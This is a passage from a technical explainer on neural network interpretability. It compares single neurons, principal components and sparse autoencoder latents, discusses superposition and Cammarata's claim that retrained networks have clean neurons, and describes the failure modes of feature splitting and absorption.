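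This example needs negative activations, which a gated neuron can produce and a ReLU neuron can't. If two features each activate some neurons in a ReLU layer and their directions are perpendicular, they must use different neurons. If the directions aren't perpendicular, features can share neurons even when they don't outnumber them. With directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, both features activate both neurons, and suitable reading vectors recover each feature exactly. Because the directions overlap and both features are recoverable, this could count as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues use, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The nonlinearity creates a training pressure against such sharing, but the pressure is weak if the features rarely occur together.

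Some computations also require mixing. A network can multiply two numbers with the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. ReLU neurons can approximate the squares, and some of them will be active when x + y is large. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both, although the layer represents only two quantities. Whether such a neuron is mixed depends on whether x + y counts as a feature.

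In a nonlinear representation, features aren't directions. Suppose a neuron's activation z is 2 for text about dice and 5 for poetry. The next layer can separate the two: ReLU(z − 4) is 1 for poetry and 0 for dice, while ReLU(z − 1) − 2ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(z − 3) is 1 for dice and 0 for poetry. If features were directions, a larger activation would mean more of the same feature, but here multiplying the activation by 2.5 changes the feature from dice to poetry. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports a similar effect in InceptionV1, where scaling one layer's activations changed what later layers represented. This is only suggestive, because scaling also changes the size of the activations relative to the next layer's fixed biases, which could have the same effect even if features are directions.

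A compositional code assigns each item a pattern, and the individual neurons in that pattern need not mean anything on their own. Three on/off neurons can represent eight cities as 000 to 111, and each neuron is then active for four cities that may have nothing else in common. Unlike features in superposition, these patterns can't reliably be added to represent two items at once. If Lima is 100 and Oslo is 001, a text about both would produce 101, which stands for a third city. A network might use such a code to memorize arbitrary data, but the known constructions often need extremely precise weights that training is unlikely to find.

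Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2023) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, the result was that random initial weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise can keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

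For a rough estimate of how common such accidents could be, suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one on average, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Reducing that average to below one would take almost 5,000 neurons. Extra width therefore reduces accidental sharing only slowly, and the pairs that share should change whenever training starts from different random weights.

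### Principal components in AlexNet

The clearest evidence for rotation comes from AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares its neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons. The components form a dense code, since a typical one combines many neurons and is nonzero on nearly every input.

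Dey and colleagues visualized a direction by generating a series of images for points along it. They showed 22 participants each series twice, once in order and once shuffled, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

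They also measured completeness, meaning how much of a layer's function an explanation covers. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations. It took the 2,782 neurons that varied most to account for the same share. In most layers, removing the top components reduced the classifier's accuracy more than removing the top neurons did.

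The variance comparison necessarily favours components, because no other 42 directions could capture more variance. But the size of the gap shows that thousands of neurons vary together in a few dozen main patterns. If their activations were uncorrelated, the components would just be the individual neurons. A description of one neuron therefore covers a small piece of a shared pattern. The user study is better evidence about interpretability, although people can see that a series of images changes smoothly without being able to say what the direction means.

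*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reported that randomly rotating AlexNet's axes makes them match fewer concepts. This does not contradict the result for principal components, which are a carefully chosen rotation rather than a random one. The two studies also used different tests.

Dey and colleagues' results count against interpreting single neurons because another set of axes did better. But those axes don't outnumber the neurons, so the results don't support superposition. If superposition were the whole problem, no rotation could give each feature its own axis. The results don't rule out superposition either, because a feature present in one image in 1,000 adds little to the variance. AlexNet could be storing many such features in the 20% of the variance that the 42 components leave out.

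Perpendicular directions may not be the best choice even without superposition. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tried several methods on artificial filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis missed angle, but independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions, found all three.

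### The cat and car neuron again

A neuron can also look mixed because the researcher hasn't recognized what its triggers share. Suppose a neuron tracks entropy. It would activate when a gas warms up and when two separate gases mix, and someone who knew little physics might think these triggers were unrelated. Automatic measures can mislead in a similar way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In a collection of film reviews, the most active neurons for positive and negative reviews overlapped by over 60%, compared with 30% by chance. But these two classes of text are very similar, differing mainly in their verdict on the film.

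In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known mixed neuron, the cat and car neuron, in this way. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made that neuron famous, and started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. Cammarata labels the new essay informal and a working hypothesis. Goodfire, which published both the essay and the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

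Cammarata holds that the neuron detects a V shape. According to the summary in Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology news report, the evidence is that the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron. Balls, wheels and round faces push its input below zero. Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, every negative input produces an activation of zero. Round shapes help to show what the neuron's weights measure, but later layers can't use the neuron to tell a ball from any other image that produces zero activation.

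In this account, the original mistake came from feature visualization, which tended to add whiskers and fur because InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team instead constrained the visualizations to follow the way real images activate the network.

Flames and spray are good evidence for the V shape, because no one would expect a neuron that detects "cat faces and car fronts" to respond to them. Cat legs, the third trigger in *Zoom In*, fit the V shape less obviously. A stronger test would use images made to separate the two explanations. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V without a cat or car, but not to a cat or car without a V.

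Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In it, a neuron that detects cars connects to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car signal across these dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car signal this way. According to Leiphone, tracing and ablation experiments showed that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, which include cars seen from the front. Circuits for both cars and dogs use these neurons' output.

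This correction matters more than the one about the V, because storing a feature is useful only if a later part of the network uses it. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so there is very little direct evidence of superposition in InceptionV1's circuits, although researchers have traced only a small fraction of the possible circuits.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, and two reinterpreted examples can't explain why. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look even worse. Since InceptionV1 appeared in 2014, researchers have found architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained the network with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable.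 The original architecture still produced messy deep layers when retrained, so better tools can't account for the whole difference.

Cammarata also trained versions spanning a 300-fold range in size and found all of them broadly interpretable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller networks, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

The retraining is Cammarata's best evidence, since it removed the mixing without making the network larger. But an architecture also affects how much each layer has to represent. Residual connections, for example, let information bypass a layer, so that layer no longer has to preserve everything later layers need. If the original layers overflowed because they had too much to represent, they were short of the room that superposition is supposed to make up for. The experiment shows that the mixing was avoidable,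 but superposition may still have contributed to it.

A more direct test is to create a shortage of neurons. As Leiphone describes it, Cammarata cut layer 3b, an early layer, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten took on a broader but coherent role. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage caused unrelated features to share neurons, these ten should have become jumbled.

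However, the toy models of superposition don't clearly predict a jumble in this case. Superposition helped those models only when features were sparse, and features that often occurred together merged into one direction when the models had very few dimensions. Curves appear in almost every photograph, often at several angles at once, so a single broad curve detector is compatible with both theories. So is a neuron that responds to many kinds of car, if those kinds tend to appear in similar scenes. Narrowing a layer that has to represent many rare, independent features would be a better test of the two theories.

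### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds triggers similar to those it already has, then others similar to the new ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Leiphone gives an example from vision, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

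The two theories differ over which features share a neuron. In superposition, unrelated features can share one because they rarely occur together, which means many other combinations would have worked about as well. In recursive generalization, every new trigger should resemble an old one. Copies of the network saved during training can help distinguish the theories by showing whether the neuron learned "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata followed the least legible neurons found in the retrained original architecture, and reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

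But people can connect almost any two things in enough steps. If every trigger has 20 plausible neighbours, three steps can reach up to 8,000 things. "Do it yourself" is convincing because it takes only two steps, each easy to state. Broccoli is much less convincing. Dey and colleagues met the same problem in 2020 when they interpreted directions in InceptionV1's first layers. They warned that people are more likely to notice a change they expect, which invites confirmation bias.

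IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing, but thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. Answering that question also requires judging which things are related, so researchers need a way to judge this without knowing the answer. They could mix sets of triggers that each come from one neuron with sets assembled from different neurons, and ask judges which sets contain related triggers. Or they could look at a half-trained network and predict a neuron's next trigger before training continues.

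Even if recursive generalization passed these tests, superposition could still occur. Recursive generalization is about which features share a neuron, while superposition is about how many features a layer represents. A layer could represent more features than it has dimensions even if each neuron responded only to related features. Many neurons in the toy networks that computed absolute values would also have looked clean at high activations, despite superposition. To settle whether superposition occurs, researchers would have to count how many features they can recover from a layer.

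Image classifiers are also a relatively easy case. InceptionV1 distinguishes 1,000 categories of image, and its last hidden layer has 1,024 filters, enough for one neuron per category. A language model has to represent far more things, many of them extremely rare, and superposition should help most under those conditions. We therefore can't infer from retrained vision models how mixed a language model's neurons are.

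For language models, Cammarata relies on separate evidence, mainly a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that neurons in language models contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America (2026). That criticism applies more to the step from images to text than to the retraining of InceptionV1, which other researchers can repeat.

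## How does a sparse autoencoder turn dense activations into readable units?

One response to neurons that look mixed, whatever the cause, is to stop using neurons as the units. A layer's activations contain the same information whichever directions we use to describe them, so researchers can look for directions that are easier to interpret than the neurons' own axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such directions from examples. Researchers call its units latents and use them instead of neurons to explain the model.

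SAEs came into wide use in interpretability in 2023. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of vision models, still describes them as the dominant remedy for neurons that respond to unrelated things. But the best-known comparisons of SAEs with neurons date from 2023 and 2024 and use language models that are long obsolete. Newer comparisons have had more mixed results.

### From activations to latents and back

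An SAE learns from the activations of one layer, in a model whose own weights stay fixed. The basic version works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the layer's activation vector x for each token.
2. The encoder turns x into one activation per latent, f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc). Each row of W_enc belongs to one latent. The latent takes the dot product of its row with x − b, adds its own bias from b_enc, and outputs zero if the result is negative.
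3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i.
4. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, averaged over many tokens.

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions dᵢ need a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

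The sparsity penalty determines which directions the SAE learns. The penalty is lower for one large activation than for two moderate ones, so the SAE tends to learn a single latent for two neurons that often activate together in a fixed ratio. If the neurons usually activate separately, a separate latent for each gives a lower penalty, so the SAE can also end up learning the individual neurons.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096. Some latents stop activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset the weights of these "dead" latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated across 100 million examples,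 and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: text in Hebrew along (1, 0), Python code along (−1/2, √3/2), and cooking along (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for Hebrew and −1/2 for each of the other features, so it reacts to all three. (Gated neurons can have negative activations.)

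An SAE with three latents could use the feature directions for both encoding and decoding, with all biases at zero. The table shows what happens when each feature present has a strength of 1. Each of the last two columns lists Hebrew, Python and cooking in that order.

| Text | Neurons | Dot products | Latents after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew prose | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Python code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
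| Hebrew recipe | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Python program with Hebrew recipes | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference, as it did for the triangles in the toy models, and the latents recover the feature exactly. If two are active, as in the Hebrew recipe, the right two latents activate, but at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, like equal amounts of red, green and blue in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' colour example, and no latent activates.

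A sparse autoencoder can miss the weaker of two active features. If Hebrew has a strength of 1 and cooking 0.4, the dot products are 0.8 for Hebrew and −0.1 for cooking, so the cooking latent stays at zero.

How much these errors matter depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is independently active on 5% of tokens, then among tokens with at least one active feature, 95% have only one, 5% have two, and 0.1% have all three.

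### One pass instead of a search

Classical sparse coding, such as Olshausen and Field's, also uses a dictionary but has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the coefficients that reproduce that input with the lowest penalty. On the Hebrew recipe, this search can recover both features at full strength. Many combinations of coefficients fit, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the vector unchanged. Among the combinations with no negative coefficients, the one with the smallest total is 1 for Hebrew, 1 for cooking and 0 for Python.

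An encoder that computes one dot product per latent can't match this, whatever its weights. The three directions add up to zero, so the dot products of any encoder row with them also add up to zero. A row that gives 1 for Hebrew must give −1 in total for Python and cooking, so at least one of those features lowers the Hebrew latent's activation when the two occur together. A bias can't correct this, because it shifts the activation by the same amount however strong the features are.

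Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the weaker SAE because it can train on billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that a search might recover features that the model itself can't access, since its later layers don't run a search on their inputs. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to separate overlapping features. This makes it more plausible that the model can use the features an SAE finds, but doesn't show that it does.

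### TopK and JumpReLU

As a side effect, the penalty on the sum of the activations lowers large activations along with small ones. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and its latent has an activation of f. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training pushes the latent towards 0.9 even though the correct value is 1.

Two variants avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The penalty usually depends on how many latents are active, not how strongly they activate.

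Suppose four latents have values of 3, 0.4, 0.3 and −1 before the nonlinearity. An ordinary ReLU keeps the first three. Adding a bias of −0.5 first would remove the two small values but also reduce the 3 to 2.5. TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both remove the small values and leave the 3 unchanged. If a token has two large values, such as 3 and 2.8, TopK drops the 2.8 while JumpReLU keeps both. TopK thus sets the same limit on active latents for every token, however complex the text is.

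Weak activations are also the hardest to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that setting them to zero can make latents more specific without increasing reconstruction error much.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the whole MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders in 2024, and researchers mainly use them to trace circuits.

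A transcoder's latents resemble neurons more closely than an SAE's do. Each latent detects one direction in the residual stream and, when active, adds another direction to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that keeping only an ordinary MLP's strongest neuron activations for each token turns it into a narrow transcoder. They count the positive and negative poles of a gated neuron as separate units. When a neuron activates strongly, its activation is roughly the product of the input's dot products with the gate and up vectors, so the positive pole responds most to the sum of those vectors and the negative pole to their difference.

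### What kind of unit is a latent?

Unlike a neuron, a latent exists only in the autoencoder, and the model would run the same way without it. One latent that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. A latent's direction can also combine many neurons. In this latent's direction, 27 neurons have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1.

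Someone who studied the 512 neurons one at a time would probably have missed this feature. One neuron had a single Arabic example among its 20 strongest, and the others had none. The neuron whose activations were most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent doesn't detect all Arabic text either, since it didn't activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", although another latent did.

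Because an SAE learns from activations on real text, it might find patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues tested this by setting the Arabic latent to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. When they trained a second transformer from different random weights, its SAE had an Arabic latent whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. These tests are good evidence that the Arabic latent reflects something in the model, although the researchers chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to identify by computer.

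The researcher also decides how many units there are. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. If a layer had one correct set of features, the curve might bend at the right setting, so they took the lack of a bend as some evidence that there isn't one correct dictionary. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred units that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. The number of units for "the" therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size.

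A latent has two directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and they can have different meanings. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the encoder's direction with the model's input tokens, and the decoder's direction with the tokens it makes more likely. They counted a latent as having a token-level meaning if its ten most closely related tokens had similar spellings and vectors, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. The related tokens for one such latent included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

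On the decoder side, about a quarter of the latents passed in two Gemma-2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the first layers and over half did in the last. The shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers barely changed when they varied the thresholds. Zeroing a latent that passed changed the score of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents that failed. A latent that fails this test can still have a function, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, but a description of the text that activates it won't necessarily reveal that function.

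### Ratings of latents and neurons in 2023

Bricken and colleagues had a coauthor, Adam Jermyn, rate latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 units on a scale from 0 to 14. Higher scores went to confident, specific descriptions that fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

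Two automated tests gave smaller differences in the same direction. In one, which resembled OpenAI's simulation test, latents scored significantly higher than neurons. In the other, a language model had to decide from a unit's description whether the unit makes a given token more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap between 0 and 12 is too large for minor flaws in the ratings to explain, but it comes from one rater and one very small model. Such a model has few neurons for everything it represents, so each neuron may respond to an unusually wide mix of inputs. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We can't assume that the median neuron in a current model would also score 0.

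The comparison also had several latents for every neuron, so each latent could cover a narrower range of text, and narrow units are often easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that this wasn't the main reason for the difference. Their latents scored about equally well whether the dictionary had more or fewer latents than the layer had dimensions, although small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. High scores alone therefore don't show that a layer has more features than dimensions.

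Cunningham and colleagues studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using the automatic scoring method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. They compared latents with four other kinds of direction: the layer's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Latents had the highest average scores in the early layers of the residual stream. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M they scored about as well as independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

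Scores varied widely between latents, even when the average was high. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The best of these responded to the digit 5, and the worst had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object". Latents that respond to a specific token can be very selective. One responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in words like "let's".

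Most of these results compare latents with coordinates of the residual stream, which has no neurons in the sense used here. Cunningham and colleagues found those coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions, so outperforming them is little evidence that latents are easier to interpret than MLP neurons. They also tried MLP layers, where many latents were more interpretable than neurons but many others rarely or never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

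### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working latents.

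One latent in the largest SAE responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues tested such descriptions by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages for each of four latents, from irrelevant to a clean match. The descriptions fitted all the strong activations well, but weaker ones less well. The researchers had picked these four latents because their meanings were straightforward, so the result shows how well a description can fit a latent, but not how well one typically does.

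They also steered the model by changing latents while it was running. When they fixed the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Raising this latent made the model produce an error message for correct code, while lowering it far below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on small details of the prompt.

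The code experiments are more informative, because the latent's effect in both directions matches a description based only on the text that activates it. But they don't show that latents are better than neurons for steering. A researcher can also steer with a neuron by fixing its activation at a high value, which adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. And setting a latent to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

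### What people see in images

The largest comparison with human participants used image classifiers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people online, 392 of whom completed the experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly or not at all, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Each participant was tested on only one kind of unit, either neurons or learned dictionary directions.

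Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE to learn the directions. It approximates a table A of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, as the product ZDᵀ. The columns of D are directions, the rows of Z list how much of each direction an input contains, and neither matrix can contain negative numbers. An SAE can learn directions with negative entries, but no real activation vector in these networks could lie along one, because their activations are never negative. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and picked the direction that was most often the strongest.

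In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without recognizing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating images were mostly of monkeys, for instance, participants could reject the new image with a monkey in it. The later experiments therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

| Network | Matched categories | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with neurons |
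|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the raw scores understate the differences. In the second ResNet50 experiment, if participants guessed whenever they didn't recognize the pattern, they recognized it in about 70% of trials with dictionary directions and 52% with neurons. The advantage of dictionary directions grew in deeper layers. The directions also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the patterns that participants recognized more easily were also ones the networks used.

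These results are more convincing than one researcher's ratings, but they come from a case that favours the dictionary. Colin and colleagues used a representative sample of neurons, but picked the most prominent of ten directions for each one. They also learned the directions from small sets of related images, and recommend testing dictionaries for whole layers. Ten directions are far fewer than the neurons in any of these layers, so the dictionary's advantage doesn't depend on having more units than neurons, as was also true of the small dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained. Participants saw only images that activated a unit strongly or hardly at all, so the experiments don't test its intermediate activations.

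*Capability ≠ Interpretability* objects to this type of task because participants can still succeed by elimination, and how often they can do so varies between networks. This is a bigger problem for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that ResNet50 is more interpretable than VGG16 than for the comparison of neurons and directions within one network. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the categories only partly solved the problem.

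### Newer comparisons in language models

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared latents with a model's own coordinates on five sets of labelled text. They scored how much a unit's activations differ between classes, such as sports news and business news, from 0 if the distribution is the same for every class to 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On a set with 14 classes, the average score for Gemma-2-2B was 0.405 for the model's coordinates, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. The results for the other sets were similar. But a unit that is active for only one class automatically scores 1, which favours units that are rarely active.

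They then tried to make the model worse at recognizing one class without affecting the others. Their most careful method estimates the probability that an activation comes from the target class and reduces the activation by that proportion. If a unit has an activation of 5 and the probability is 80%, the method lowers the activation to 1. In 38 of 40 comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, the method was more selective when applied to latents than to the model's coordinates. When the researchers set units to zero instead, latents were better in only 19 of 40. So latents made precise changes easier, but they still mixed classes enough that removing them entirely often harmed other classes.

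Fereidouni and colleagues use the word "neurons" for coordinates of the residual stream after the final layer. Most of the results from Cunningham and colleagues have the same limitation. Neither study shows that latents would have as large an advantage over MLP neurons as they have over residual stream coordinates.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made that comparison with transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They tested whether a language model could tell the examples that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as latents when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The second result fits the earlier ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which also covered the whole range. The results suggest that latents have an advantage over neurons mainly at moderate and weak activations, which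 also tend to affect the model's output less.

Many of the latents matched individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's own. Across 13 transcoders, these latents accounted for around half of all latent activations in late layers, but few in early layers. In the late layers of the largest Gemma model (27 billion parameters), they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of the activations. The frequent matches are notable because the transcoders had to learn their directions from data.

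Some of the remaining latents have no matching single neuron. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. The neurons still scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at distinguishing text with the phrase from text without it. A neuron can detect a phrase reliably in a test while responding even more strongly to other things, much as Gurnee and colleagues found with the neurons for "social security".

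Latents can also separate the meanings of mixed neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons are mixed and that a transcoder can separate their meanings. They are unsure how closely these latents match the way the model itself represents "red" or the two-word phrases.

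## Where do sparse autoencoders mislead?

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for reconstructing activations with few active latents. It doesn't directly reward finding the features the model uses, so the SAE will learn a less faithful dictionary if that gives a lower loss. The resulting errors are hard to notice because the text that activates a latent most strongly usually looks fine.

### Splitting and absorption

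Suppose a model represents maths along one direction, and adds a perpendicular direction when the maths is algebra and another when it is geometry. An SAE with only one latent will learn something close to the maths direction. With two, it can learn "maths plus algebra" and "maths plus geometry" instead, which researchers call feature splitting. Each text still activates one latent and the reconstruction improves, but no latent represents maths in general any more.

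In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". In cases like this, a classifier that used both latents had an F1 score 0.05 to 0.1 higher than one that used only the better latent.

A split like this does little harm once someone has noticed it, but it is still unclear how many latents "starts with L" should have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units. Adding certain latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But training another SAE on the larger dictionary's directions showed that many of them were combinations. In one such experiment, a latent for "Einstein"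 broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask suggests choosing the size that suits the task.

Absorption does more damage, because it makes a latent unreliable while its meaning still seems clear. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model represents "short" and "starts with S" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. An SAE could activate one latent for each feature, for a total activation of 2. Or it could point the "short" latent halfway between the two directions, activate it at √2 (about 1.41), and leave the "starts with S" latent at zero. Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly, but the second has a 29% lower sparsity penalty. Other words that start with S still activate the "starts with S" latent, so its strongest examples don't reveal that it misses "short".

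Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. The features' directions were perpendicular, so there was no superposition. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating only when both were present.

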